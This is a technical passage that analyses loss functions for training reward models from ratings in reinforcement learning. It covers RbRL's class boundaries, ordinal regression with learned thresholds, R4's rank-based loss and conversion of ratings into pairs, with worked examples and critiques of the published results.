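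A reward model that ranks behaviour much as the environment return does may still not train the best policy. Kharyal and colleagues used TAC to compare learned reward models with the environment reward on trajectories from training. On the Cheetah-run task, the reward model from PEBBLE, a method that learns from comparisons, had a TAC of 0.88, while R4's had 0.60. But the agent trained with R4 had an average return of 748, compared with 464 for PEBBLE's. Each method generated its own trajectories, so the two TAC scores aren't strictly comparable.

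A perfect match between human judgments and the environment return may not be desirable. The contractors who judged the Ant robot for Christiano and colleagues preferred it to be upright, and the agent benefited from that preference. It couldn't have done so if their judgments had followed the environment return exactly.

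## Losses that fit class boundaries

Training a reward model on ratings means adjusting it to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the labels. The loss in RbRL, the method of White and colleagues, uses class boundaries much as the threshold model of a rater does, but applies them to the model's predicted return instead of the latent quality that a person sees.

### RbRL step by step

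The first step is to predict a return for each rated clip and rescale the returns so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1:

G = (R − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin),

where R is the clip's predicted return, and Rmin and Rmax are the lowest and highest predictions. Doubling every predicted return, or adding 100 to each, leaves G unchanged.

The second step sets the n + 1 boundaries for n classes, from B(0) = 0 to B(n) = 1. Class i runs from B(i) to B(i+1). RbRL sorts the clips by G and chooses the inner boundaries so that each class contains as many clips as the rater put in it. It places each one halfway between the G values of the clips on either side.

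Suppose ten clips have normalised returns of 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 1. If a strict rater puts seven clips in the lowest class, two in the middle and one in the highest, the first boundary goes between the seventh and eighth clips, and the second between the ninth and tenth. If a lenient rater puts two, three and five clips in those classes, the boundaries go between the second and third clips and between the fifth and sixth.

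| Histogram | First boundary | Second boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 2, 1 | (0.40 + 0.60)/2 = 0.50 | (0.80 + 1)/2 = 0.90 |
| 2, 3, 5 | (0.05 + 0.10)/2 = 0.075 | (0.20 + 0.30)/2 = 0.25 |

White and colleagues chose this rule because people use the classes in different proportions. The rule doesn't check which clips end up in which class. As long as no two clips have the same return, a reward model with random outputs matches the rater's histogram from the start, so a matching histogram doesn't show that the model has learned anything.

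The third step gives each class a probability:

Q(i) = exp(−k × (G − B(i)) × (G − B(i+1))) / S,

where S is the sum of the same exponential over all classes. If G lies inside class i, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive. For every other class it is zero or negative. The class that contains G is therefore always the most likely. The researcher sets k, which is higher for a rater with more consistent labels.

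The loss for a clip is −ln Q(label), the standard cross-entropy loss for classification, and the total loss is the sum over all clips. For the clip with G = 0.60, the strict rater's boundaries and k = 10, classes 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.25, 0.61 and 0.14. The clip adds 1.39 to the loss if the rater labelled it 0, 0.49 if the label was 1, and 1.99 if it was 2.

### The squared term cancels

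Multiplying out the exponent shows how the formula behaves. For class i it is

−kG² + k(B(i) + B(i+1))G − kB(i)B(i+1).

The first term, −kG², is the same for every class, so it cancels when we divide one probability by another. For two neighbouring classes, this leaves

ln(Q(i+1) / Q(i)) = k × (B(i+2) − B(i)) × (G − B(i+1)).

The left side is the log-odds of the higher class against the lower one. It is zero at the boundary between them and rises linearly with G. Its slope is k times the combined width of the two classes, so RbRL separates two narrow adjacent classes much less sharply than two wide ones.

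Narrow classes are often rare. If the predicted returns are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the width of a class equals its share of the clips. Rater B, from the section on histograms, put 25 of 100 clips in class 4 and 30 in class 5, but only 3 in class 8 and 1 in class 9. The combined width is 0.55 for classes 4 and 5 and 0.04 for classes 8 and 9, so the slope is about 14 times as steep for the first pair.

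Even with k = 30, the odds of a 9 against an 8 barely change, rising from 0.96 at the bottom of class 8 to 1.01 at the top of the scale. Across classes 4 and 5, the odds of a 5 against a 4 rise from 1/62 to 141. RbRL therefore hardly uses the fine distinctions Rater B made among the best clips, and merging classes 8 and 9 before training would lose very little.

Rare classes can be wide. The strict rater's top class holds one clip and is only 0.10 wide, but the class below it is 0.40 wide because the returns of the better clips are far apart. The slope between these two classes is 0.5k, compared with 0.25k between the lenient rater's two lowest classes, which hold half the clips.

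### Where the loss moves a clip

White and colleagues write that Q(i) is highest when G is at the midpoint of class i. Kharyal and colleagues repeat this and conclude that RbRL pushes all the clips in a class towards the same midpoint. The formula doesn't support this for the lowest and highest classes.

Let M(i) be the midpoint of class i. With the boundaries held fixed, a small increase in G changes ln Q(i) at the rate

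2k × (M(i) − average midpoint),

where the average covers all classes, weighted by their probabilities at that G. The top class has the highest midpoint of all, so this rate is always positive. The loss on a clip with the top label keeps falling until G reaches 1. For the same reason, the loss on a clip with the bottom label keeps falling until G reaches 0.

A middle class is most probable where the average midpoint equals its own midpoint. That point may be close to the class's midpoint or at one end of the range, depending on k and the class widths.

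| Histogram | Class | Midpoint | Lowest loss at (k = 30) | Lowest loss at (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 2 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |

White and colleagues illustrate their claim with five equally wide classes and k = 30. The three inner classes do peak within 0.003 of their midpoints, but class 0 has a probability of 0.92 at G = 0 and only 0.76 at its midpoint of 0.1. With k = 1 instead, only the middle class peaks at its midpoint. Classes 0 and 1 peak at G = 0, and classes 3 and 4 peak at G = 1.

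Training with k = 1 can still give classes 3 and 4 different returns. At any given G, the upward push is stronger on a clip with the higher label, and normalisation removes any movement the clips share. The difference between the two pushes is again k times the combined width of the classes.

### What is left of the within-class criticism

Kharyal and colleagues object that RbRL ignores differences between clips in the same class. They also offer a proof that the rater's true reward function may not minimise the RbRL loss, even if the rater makes no errors. The proof assumes that the loss is lowest when every clip is at a boundary or midpoint of its class. The 2G term in their formula for the slope of the loss seems to produce a midpoint, but it cancels in the sum over classes because the label indicators and the probabilities both add up to 1.

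The proof's conclusion is still right. Suppose four clips have true returns of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and the rater labels the first two "bad" and the last two "good". The boundary is 0.5. With k = 1, the total RbRL loss for these returns is 2.06. A reward model that erases the difference within each class, giving both bad clips 0 and both good clips 1, has the same boundary but a lower loss, 1.90.

The strength of this effect depends on k. With k = 30, both losses in the example are below 0.001, so training does little to move the clips closer together. The effect persists in narrow classes, where the probability of the right label stays well below 1. For the lenient rater's class 0, that probability is only 0.64 even at G = 0 with k = 30.

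The criticism therefore holds in a weaker form. The loss favours bunching, mostly at the ends of the range, and contains no information about which clip in a class is better, which matters most in the top class. White and colleagues accept that RbRL may learn a less refined reward than learning from comparisons would, and suggest starting with ratings and then refining the reward with comparisons.

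A trained network may still preserve some differences within a class. It has to score similar states and actions similarly, so a good clip that resembles mediocre ones will tend to get a lower return than a good clip that doesn't. To see how much predicted returns bunch together, an analyst can plot them for each label, ideally on clips left out of training.

### How k affects the policy

*Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested values of k from 0.1 to 10 with simulated raters, on scales of two and six classes, and recommends a value near 1. That is an odd setting for a rater who never makes a mistake, because with two classes and a boundary at 0.5, the model cannot give a label a probability above 62 per cent when k is 1, or above 51 per cent when k is 0.1.

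The policies were often good anyway. On Walker, average returns stayed between 839 and 931 across all five values of k and both scales. Results on Cheetah and Quadruped varied more, but the standard errors were often large, particularly for Quadruped.

The formula for the slope suggests why such a small k can work. When k is close to zero, every class has nearly the same probability, so each clip gets a constant push up or down that depends only on its label. The push is proportional to k, but the code used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts its step sizes to the size of recent slopes and so largely cancels out changes in the overall scale of the loss. The reward model can then learn a useful order even though its class probabilities are nearly meaningless. Q is therefore not a sound estimate of how reliable a rater is.

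The same paper proposes a second formula for the class probabilities, based on the squared distance from the midpoint:

Q(i) = exp(−k × (G − M(i))²) / S.

The squared G cancels here too. The log-odds of neighbouring classes have the same slope as before, but they are zero halfway between the two class midpoints instead of at the boundary. When the classes have equal width, that halfway point is the boundary, so the two formulas are identical.

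When classes are uneven, the most likely classes under the second formula no longer match the rater's histogram. The lenient rater's upper boundary is 0.25, but class 2 becomes the most likely class only above 0.39. The formula therefore gives class 1 a higher probability than class 2 for the clip with a return of 0.30, which the boundary rule put in class 2.

### Uneven histograms and unused classes

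Very unequal class counts can harm the reward model. White and colleagues expect that correcting the imbalance would improve RbRL, but they don't test this separately. The harm could arise in at least three ways.

The loss separates narrow classes weakly. It also counts every clip equally, so a class with only one clip contributes one term in a hundred and has little influence on the network.

The third problem comes from normalising returns within each training batch. White and colleagues define the normalised return over all the rated clips, but later descriptions of RbRL, including the one in *Performance Optimization*, normalise within the batch. If 95 per cent of labels are "bad", about 19 per cent of random batches of 32 clips will contain only "bad" clips. In such a batch, class 0 takes up the whole range from 0 to 1, and the other classes shrink to a point at 1. The loss then falls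 as the clips' predicted returns move closer to the lowest in the batch, which doesn't teach the model how bad clips differ from good ones.

With only 100 ratings from a single rater, an analyst can avoid this problem by normalising the returns and placing the boundaries using all 100 clips at once.

Classes that a rater never uses also cause problems, because RbRL gives an empty class zero width but still assigns it some probability. Suppose the scale has three classes, the rater never uses the top one, and the boundary between the other two is at 0.5. The unused class becomes a point at 1. With k = 30, the loss on a clip rated in the middle class is then lowest at 0.68 instead of 1, so training pulls the rater's best clips down. Renumbering the rater's classes before training, as suggested for reading histograms, removes this effect.

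### Moving the boundaries of a simulated rater

RbRL sometimes does worse with more classes, which *Performance Optimization* attributes to uneven numbers of clips in each class. According to the paper, raters usually label clips early in training, when a random policy produces clips of uneven quality. This may be part of the explanation. But more classes helped on Walker in White and colleagues' simulated experiments, where splitting the clips into more classes would probably also have left some classes with few clips.

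The most relevant experiment in the paper is the Cheetah test mentioned in the section on choosing a scale, in which an assumed maximum return sets the simulated rater's standards. The researchers tried maximums of 15, 20, 25 and 30, with five runs each. With two classes, a clip needed a return of 7.5, 10, 12.5 or 15, respectively, to count as good. With six classes, the top class began at 12.5, 16.7, 20.8 or 25.

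With both formulas, the policy's return depended on the maximum. The second formula did best at 15 on both scales. These results suggest that RbRL doesn't fully correct for how strict or lenient a rater is, even though it places its boundaries to match each rater's histogram.

Strict and lenient raters also provide different information. If hardly any clip reaches 15, a rater with that boundary puts nearly all the clips in the same class, and no choice of loss can recover the differences among them. The paper doesn't give the class counts for each setting, so it is unclear whether the best boundaries divided the clips most evenly. With five runs per setting, some of the differences between settings may also be due to chance.

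### Balancing the classes and changing the loss

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested remedies in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, an AI model that takes images and text as input, rate images or short image sequences from robot tasks against a written description of the goal. When they trained RbRL on these ratings, batches with only one class disrupted the placement of boundaries, and the reward model tended to predict the most common class for everything.

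They made three changes:

- Stratified sampling makes sure that every batch contains clips from all the classes.
- Class weights depend on how common each class is, to make up for the imbalance.
- Mean absolute error replaces cross-entropy, to reduce the influence of wrong labels.

The third change uses the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, which equals 2 × (1 − Q(label)). This multiplies the cross-entropy push on each clip by 2Q(label). If the model gives a clip's label a probability of 5 per cent, the multiplier is 18 times smaller than for a label with 90 per cent. A mistaken label therefore does less damage, but the model also learns less from a correct label it hasn't learned to expect, such as the first few examples of excellent behaviour.

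Luu and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, testing on three simulated robot-arm tasks: sweeping a puck into a hole, opening a drawer and kicking a ball into a goal. Mean absolute error gave the largest improvement over the original RbRL. Stratified sampling and class weights also helped, mainly on the puck and drawer tasks, but the researchers removed those two together, so their separate effects are unknown. Each result is an average of only three runs.

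The large benefit of mean absolute error is hard to explain from the paper's formula. The formula has no k, which is equivalent to setting k = 1. With three classes, every probability then lies between about 0.12 and 0.64. The multiplier can vary by at most a factor of five, which seems too little to make the model ignore wrong labels. The code may use a larger k, or the benefit may come from something else.

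It is also uncertain whether these remedies would help with human ratings, because a person whose attention wanders may make different errors from an AI model that misreads an image. Giving every class the same total weight is risky when some classes are tiny. Rater A put 38 clips in class 0 and one in class 4, so the single clip in class 4 would count as much as all 38 clips in class 0, even if its label was a mistake. Stratified sampling has a related drawback, because the same clip has to appear in every batch.

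Most raters can label every singleton clip a second time in less than a minute, which settles much of this doubt. If the rater gives the same label again, a higher weight is easier to defend; if not, merging the class with its neighbour is safer. When the rater is unavailable, a reasonable compromise is to cap the weights, for instance at five times the weight of the most common class.

### Learning the thresholds

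A method can learn the boundaries together with the reward model instead of calculating them from the histogram. Statisticians have long done this with ordinal regression, which predicts ordered categories. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. In the paper's data, people compared two answers to the same prompt on a seven-level scale, from −3 (significantly worse) to 3 (significantly better).

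Let s be the reward model's score for the first answer minus its score for the second. Six thresholds divide the possible values of s into seven intervals. The probability of a label is

L(upper threshold − s) − L(lower threshold − s),

where L(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and the missing thresholds at the two ends are plus and minus infinity. This is the threshold model of a rater from the first section, with L in place of Φ, which has a similar shape. To use it for single clips, an analyst would replace s with the clip's predicted return and use n − 1 thresholds for n classes.

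The log-odds that a label is above a given threshold are s minus the threshold, so they change with s at the same rate at every threshold, however narrow the classes on either side. A narrow class still has a low probability, at most 24 per cent if it is one unit wide, but training can widen it if the labels support the distinction.

Ordinal regression also pulls on returns within classes. The probability of a middle class is highest at its exact midpoint, so Kharyal and colleagues' description of RbRL fits ordinal regression better than it fits RbRL. Clips in the end classes have no best position, and the loss keeps falling as their returns move outwards.

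Without the normalisation that RbRL uses, a model that already puts every example in the right interval can lower its loss further by multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number greater than one. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that there is then no finite best solution. They add a penalty on the squared thresholds to keep the thresholds from growing without limit. The size of the penalty affects how confident the model can become, much as k does in RbRL.

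The experiments compared ordinal regression with three simpler ways of using graded preferences: requiring a larger score difference for stronger preferences, giving stronger preferences more weight, and turning each level into a fixed probability. All three need numbers that the researcher picks by hand. The tests covered 12 combinations of three language models, two training datasets and two benchmarks. The main version of ordinal regression, which assumes that the thresholds are symmetric around zero, beat all three in seven of them.

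But ordinal regression scored only about 0.2 percentage points higher on average than the best alternative in each combination. This comparison slightly favors the alternatives, since nobody knows in advance which one will do best.

The clearer advantage was in predicting the strength of a preference. On 448 test examples, the model predicted the exact level 30 per cent of the time and came within one level 73 per cent of the time. The researchers also fitted thresholds to reward models that had already been trained in the three simpler ways. None of these exceeded 16 per cent for the exact level or 49 per cent for within one level. Learning the thresholds during training therefore seems to change the rewards themselves. These tests don't show whether this would produce better policies.

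### One set of thresholds for everyone

Afsharrad and colleagues also shifted labels by one level to imitate raters with a systematic bias. Even when they shifted every label, the average benchmark score hardly changed. They attribute this to the thresholds, which can move to offset the bias. If all raters are equally lenient, the rewards don't have to change.

Differences in leniency are harder to handle because the method uses one set of thresholds for the whole dataset. In the six-clip example from the first section, Rater 1 labels clips C and D as 1, and Rater 2 labels both as 0. No shared threshold can reproduce both sets of labels, so the model must treat part of the difference as random error, even though neither rater made a mistake. The same problem arises in RbRL if an analyst merges the raters' histograms before placing the boundaries.

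An analyst can avoid this by training a separate model for each person, as Kharyal and colleagues did in their user study, or by giving each rater their own thresholds. Both methods require knowing who gave each label, so neither can be used on HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets that Afsharrad and colleagues used.

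## Losses that use only the order of the classes

RbRL and ordinal regression both place boundaries between classes, either calculated from the histogram or learned. The loss in R4, the method of Kharyal and colleagues, depends only on whether clips with higher labels have higher predicted returns, so it needs no boundaries.

### How R4 trains the reward model

R4 picks one clip at random from each of the n classes and predicts a return for each. It ranks these returns from 0 (lowest) to n − 1 (highest) and compares each clip's rank with its label. The loss is the average squared difference:

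loss = (1/n) × Σ (rank − label)².

Here is one draw from a four-class scale:

| Label | Predicted return | Rank | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The loss is 2/4, or 0.5. It would fall to zero if the two middle clips swapped returns. Raising the best clip's return from 9 to 900 would not change the loss. Two clips with the same label never appear in the same draw, so R4 doesn't push their returns closer together, whereas RbRL can.

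Ordinary ranks are hard to train with because a network learns by making small changes that reduce the loss, and a small change in a return usually leaves the ranks unchanged. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks, which can fall between whole numbers, from a sorting method by Blondel and colleagues (2020). The regularisation strength, which is 1 in R4, determines how far apart two returns must be before their ranks become whole numbers.

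Suppose the two middle clips had returns of 4.4 (label 1) and 4.0 (label 2). In the standard form of the sorting method, their ranks would be 1.7 and 1.3, which differ by the same 0.4 as the returns. The loss would be about 0.25, and would reach its minimum once the clip labelled 2 was a full unit above the other.

This also means some mistakes produce no correction. In the table, the middle clips are in the wrong order, with returns three units apart. At that distance their ranks are whole numbers, so narrowing the gap slightly leaves the loss at 0.5. The model can learn to fix the mistake only from draws in which the returns are closer together. A higher regularisation strength makes uncorrected mistakes less likely but blurs the ranks more. Kharyal and colleagues varied the strength on Inverted Double Pendulum, a task in which a cart balances two linked poles. With strengths between 0.065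 and 1, 83 per cent of runs learned a successful policy.

### What the theorem guarantees

Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward function has the lowest R4 loss exactly when it gives every clip in a higher class a higher return than every clip in a lower class. They call the set of reward functions with the lowest loss complete because it includes every function that orders the clips this way, and minimal because it includes no others.

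The theorem has four assumptions:

- A fixed reward function determines the return that the rater sees in each clip.
- The labels divide these returns into classes, without any errors.
- The network is able to represent the rater's reward function.
- The sorting method gives exact ranks.

If all the classes are in order, the ranks in every draw equal the labels, so the loss is zero. Conversely, if the loss is zero in every possible draw, any two clips with different labels must be in the right order, because some draw contains both.

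Of these assumptions, people are least likely to meet the one that labels contain no errors. If a mistaken label puts two items in the wrong order, the rater's own reward function no longer has zero loss. A network flexible enough to fit the mistake can still reach zero, in which case the correct reward function is not among those with the lowest loss. Drift in the rater's standards can have the same effect.

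The theorem also does not determine the order within each class. The six clips from the first section have 720 possible orders. Eight of these fit Rater 1's labels and 24 fit Rater 2's. All 24 have zero loss on Rater 2's labels, including one that reverses the four clips Rater 2 labelled 0.

A loss that counts the pairs of clips a reward function puts in the wrong order would have the same set of best solutions as R4. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer R4 to a loss that favours similar rewards for clips in the same class, but not to other losses that use only the order of the classes.

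A second theorem allows the soft ranks to be slightly wrong. Suppose each rank is off by at most ε. A correct order then has a loss of at most ε², while swapping two neighbouring clips costs at least 2(1 − ε)²/n. The loss can distinguish the two cases if the second number is larger, which requires

ε < (√(2n) − 2) / (n − 2).

The limit is 0.41 for four classes, 0.37 for six, 0.33 for eight and 0.29 for 12. It falls because the loss averages over n clips, so a single swap makes less difference on a long scale.

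Two clips with equal returns have soft ranks that are each off by 0.5, which is above all these limits. The theorem therefore covers only reward models that separate the clips enough. For two neighbouring clips that are well away from the rest, the returns must differ by at least 0.17 with four classes and 0.42 with 12. A model that orders the clips correctly but gives them nearly equal returns can have a high loss, although training can fix this by spreading the returns out.

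### How much weight each clip gets

A single draw gives an unreliable estimate of how to adjust the network, so R4 makes 64 draws per update and averages the loss over them. Each draw takes one clip from every class, however many clips the class has, so clips in small classes get much more weight than clips in large ones.

The table shows the effect for Rater A from the section on histograms. For comparison, the last column gives the number of clips with a different label that each clip could be paired with.

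| Class | Clips | Average uses per clip in an R4 update | Possible pairs per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 1.7 | 62 |
| 1 | 31 | 2.1 | 69 |
| 2 | 18 | 3.6 | 82 |
| 3 | 12 | 5.3 | 88 |
| 4 | 1 | 64 | 99 |

In R4, the single clip in class 4 has as much weight as all the clips in class 0 combined. The class weights that Luu and colleagues added to RbRL can have the same effect, but in R4 it comes from how the method samples clips, so a user may not notice it.

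The extra weight is useful if the label is right, because the clip may be the only example of excellent behaviour. If the label is wrong, the mistake affects every draw, whereas an equally bad mistake in class 3 would affect about five draws out of 64.

Including a class with fewer than ten clips in only some of the draws, and renumbering the other classes when it is absent, could limit the risk, though this has not been tested. If a class of m clips were included in m/10 of the draws, the singleton would be used about six times instead of 64, close to the figure for a clip in class 3. Every pair of classes would still appear together in some draws, so the theorem would still hold. A simpler check is to train the reward model with and without the singleton and see whether the order of the other clips changes.

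### Noisy labels

Kharyal and colleagues analyse what happens when labels contain random errors. Suppose a clip's label varies around an average of μ. The expected squared error for a clip with rank r is then

(r − μ)² + the variance of the label.

The reward model can't change the variance, so the error is lowest when the rank equals the average label. R4 should therefore learn the right order as long as better clips have higher average labels. This is usually true when raters make occasional mistakes in both directions, but not when a rater consistently gives some excellent clips low labels.

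The analysis leaves out how R4 draws the clips, which can change the answer when the classes are uneven. Suppose Rater A's one clip in class 4 is a mistake, and it is really like the 31 clips in class 1. The average label of these 32 clips is 1.09, well below the clips in class 2. But R4 uses the mislabelled clip as often as the other 31 combined, so the average label over the draws is (1 + 4)/2, or 2.5. If the reward model can't tell the 32 clips apart, the loss is lowest when all of them are between classes 2 and 3, which puts the 31 correctly labelled clips above the better clips in class 2.

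A network that can distinguish the mislabelled clip from the other 31 could give a high return to that clip alone. The others would stay in the right place, but the policy might then learn to reproduce whatever makes the mislabelled clip different.

In a simulated test, Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with RbRL on Inverted Double Pendulum, which they chose because the two methods had similar final results there without noise. They moved a random share of the labels up or down by one class. R4 did about as well with 80 per cent of the labels moved as RbRL did with 10 per cent.

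This is a large difference, but the test is easier for R4 than it appears. The test started with four classes of equal size. If labels at the ends of the scale stay unchanged when noise would move them off it, the average labels with 80 per cent noise are 0.4, 1, 2 and 2.6, still in the right order. The classes also stay about the same size. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when a mistake lands in a class with only one clip.

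The user study is more relevant, since some participants did have singleton classes and R4 still performed better than RbRL overall. The paper shows each participant's learning curve and histogram side by side but doesn't test whether R4 performed worse for those participants than for the others.

### Policies trained on human ratings

For each participant, Kharyal and colleagues trained five reward models with each method, and then a policy on each reward model. They measured the environment return at the end of training and the area under the learning curve, which is also higher when the policy learns faster. The table shows means and standard deviations.

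| | R4 | RbRL | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, final return | −27.65 ± 6.71 | −44.62 ± 5.62 | 0.0047 |
| Reacher, area under the curve | −14,841 ± 2,836 | −23,085 ± 3,415 | 0.0059 |
| Hopper, final return | 1,410 ± 239 | 724 ± 364 | 0.0055 |
| Hopper, area under the curve | 213,166 ± 33,446 | 105,723 ± 42,150 | 0.0012 |

The paper describes its tests as Welch's t-tests, which compare two averages without assuming equal spread, but the p-values fit an ordinary t-test better. Welch's test would give a p-value of about 0.007 for Hopper's final return, which doesn't change the conclusion.

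The Hopper figures fit six raters per method, as the paper reports, but the Reacher figures fit five rather than the reported seven. The study's participant numbers have other mismatches too. Both methods used the same people's ratings, so a comparison within each person would be more natural than a test that treats the two sets of results as unrelated.

R4's advantage on Reacher is clear, but its policies still scored poorly on the environment's own reward. The clips that people rated lasted a full episode of 50 steps and had an average return of −13.27. The average R4 policy scored well below the average clip in its training data, and the average RbRL policy scored about as low as the worst clip.

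The torque penalty, which raters can't see directly, may explain much of this. A policy could bring the arm to the target in a way people like and still lose many points. Having the same participants rate videos of the final policies would be a fairer test of whether R4 learned what they wanted. For Hopper, the same comparison isn't possible because the final returns come from episodes of up to 1,000 steps, while the rated clips lasted at most 200.

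### Results with simulated ratings

Offline, with equal numbers of clips in each class, R4 had the higher average return on all three tasks. Each average comes from five runs.

| Task | R4 | RbRL | p-value, final return | p-value, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

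Kharyal and colleagues write that R4 was significantly better on at least one of the two measures in every task (p < 0.03), but their figures for Reacher are slightly weaker than that. The direction of the difference is still consistent, and these experiments isolate the effect of the loss better than the online ones because both methods learn from the same fixed ratings.

In the online experiments, where the simulated rater labels new clips as the policy learns, the results varied more by task.

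| Task | R4 | RbRL | p-value, area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 737 | 77 | below 0.001 |
| Walker-stand | 594 | 239 | 0.020 |
| Cheetah-run | 748 | 111 | 0.003 |
| Quadruped-walk | 501 | 438 | 0.22 |
| Quadruped-run | 451 | 467 | 0.49 |
| Humanoid-stand | 537 | 5 | 0.006 |

Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with four other methods on each task, so they required a p-value below 0.0125. At that threshold, R4 had a significantly better area under the curve than RbRL on three of the six tasks. The paper also gives p-values for the final returns, but they are too small to come from five runs per method. They are consistent with about 50 values per method, which suggests that the tests counted several episodes from each run as independent results.

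### How the experiments set RbRL's boundaries

RbRL's very poor results on some tasks may partly reflect how it was set up. Its average Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.02 on Cheetah-run and −0.01 on Humanoid-stand, so its reward models ranked behaviour almost independently of the environment return. On Walker-walk, RbRL reached a return of only 77, whereas Wu and colleagues got average returns above 600 with it on a Walker task. They may have used more ratings or different settings.

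One of those settings could be the class boundaries. Kharyal and colleagues call the boundaries hyperparameters, which are values the researcher has to choose, and present R4's lack of them as an advantage. But White and colleagues calculate the boundaries from the rater's own class counts.

The R4 paper doesn't explain how its RbRL runs placed the boundaries. It mentions default configurations for the online experiments, which suggests that those runs used the published rule, but it is unclear what the offline experiments and the user study used. Evenly spaced boundaries would do little harm when classes are balanced. But if the predicted returns for Rater A's clips were evenly spread, such boundaries would put 20 clips in the lowest of five classes, while the rater put 38 there. Training would then have to distort the returns to fit the labels.

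Anyone reproducing the comparison should first check in the code whether the boundaries were fixed by hand or followed the published rule. If they were fixed by hand, the results would show an advantage over a weaker version of RbRL. If they followed the rule, the results would be stronger evidence for using order alone.

### Changing the classes during training

R4 can handle a change in the number of classes without new boundaries, because the next draw just includes one clip more or fewer. In the online experiments, the simulated rater switched to coarser classes after the first 40 ratings. On Walker-walk, for example, it went from 16 classes to ten, mostly by merging those for poor behaviour. R4 could also add a class when a clip's return fell outside the current range.

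Merging classes is safe if the analyst also merges them in the old labels. If classes 0 and 1 become one class, R4 stops comparing clips from class 0 with clips from class 1, and every other comparison stays correct.

Adding a class is riskier with human raters, because earlier clips that belong in the new class keep their old labels, and R4 would learn to rank them above or below the clips in the new class. The new class also starts with only one clip, which immediately gets as much weight as all the clips in an older class combined.

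It is unclear how much the changing classes helped R4. Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 without its feedback schedule and without its rule for choosing clips, and it did about as well on two of three tasks. They didn't report a similar test with fixed classes. On Humanoid-stand, however, the thresholds stayed the same throughout and R4 still had its largest relative lead over RbRL, so changing classes can't be the main source of its advantage there.

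### Turning one rater's labels into pairs

A simpler way to use only the order of the classes is to list every pair of clips to which a rater gave different labels, treat the clip with the higher label as preferred, and train on these pairs with the comparison formula of Christiano and colleagues from the first section.

Rater A's 100 labels produce 3,563 pairs. At the speeds that White and colleagues measured, giving 100 labels takes about seven minutes, whereas comparing 3,563 pairs directly would take nearly seven hours. But the pairs are not independent evidence, because they all come from the same 100 labels, and one wrong label can affect dozens of pairs.

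Changing the scale doesn't change the pairs as long as the order of the classes stays the same. For example, labels of 0, 1 and 2 produce the same pairs as labels of 1, 5 and 100. The pairs therefore don't depend on whether the rater is strict or lenient within the classes they use, or on whether the steps between classes are equal.

For the same reason, the pairs lose three kinds of information:

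- They don't show how far apart two labels were. A 4 against a 0 counts the same as a 1 against a 0.
- They don't show whether a clip was good in absolute terms, only that it was better than another.
- They leave out clips with the same label. For Rater A, this removes 1,387 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or 28 per cent.

R4 discards much the same information. It compares clips with all the classes at once, so a class 4 clip adds more to the loss if it ranks lowest than if it ranks second, but the best solutions depend only on order. One argument for collecting ratings is that they can express "both of these are bad", but R4's loss doesn't use that information.

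Discarding information about absolute quality can affect the policy. In Reacher, adding 1 to the reward at every step raises the return of all clips equally, so neither the order nor the best policy changes. In Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, so a higher reward per step makes staying upright more valuable, and a negative reward can make an early fall the best option. The Hopper clips vary in length, so their order gives the model some evidence about the right reward level. Cutting all the clips to the same length would remove that evidence.

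*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* argues that a reward model only needs to preserve the correct ranking. A correct ranking is enough for choosing the best of several finished answers, but not always for training a policy whose actions have uncertain results. In the self-driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a crash has a higher expected return than staying parked. If a crash were worth −150 instead of −50, a safe drive, staying parked and a crash would still rank in the same order, but the gamble's expected return would fall from 4 to −6, below the 0 for staying parked. Labels that give only the order can't show which reward function the rater has in mind.

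### Large classes dominate the pairs

Pairing every clip avoids R4's heavy weight on singletons but creates a different imbalance. Rater A's class 0 appears in 66 per cent of the pairs, and a third of all pairs are between classes 0 and 1. Only 12 pairs (0.3 per cent) compare the top two classes. Training would mostly teach the model to distinguish bad from mediocre behaviour.

| | All pairs | R4 draws |
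|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between classes 0 and 1 | 33% | 10% |
| Comparisons among classes 2, 3 and 4 | 7% | 30% |
| Comparisons that include the singleton | 3% | 40% |

Choosing two classes at random and then one clip from each would give the same percentages as R4 and the same dependence on a single label. A compromise is to give extra weight to pairs among the better classes but limit how often any one clip appears.

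The two losses also respond differently to mistakes. In the first table of this section, the clips labelled 1 and 2 are in the wrong order by three units, and R4 gets no correction from that draw. The comparison formula gives the right order a probability of only 5 per cent, so its correction is 95 per cent of the maximum. This stronger correction helps if the label is right but does harm if it is wrong. The difference may partly explain why R4 copes well with noisy labels, though Kharyal and colleagues don't test this.

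Pairs with the same label may still be useful. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu et al., 2025) found that including some tied examples improved reward models trained on comparisons. With ratings, a tie means only that two clips fell in the same class. Treating all 703 pairs within Rater A's class 0 as equal would train the model to give those clips similar rewards, which is the problem R4 avoids. It makes more sense to use ties from narrow classes, or to ask the rater to compare a few clips within the top class.

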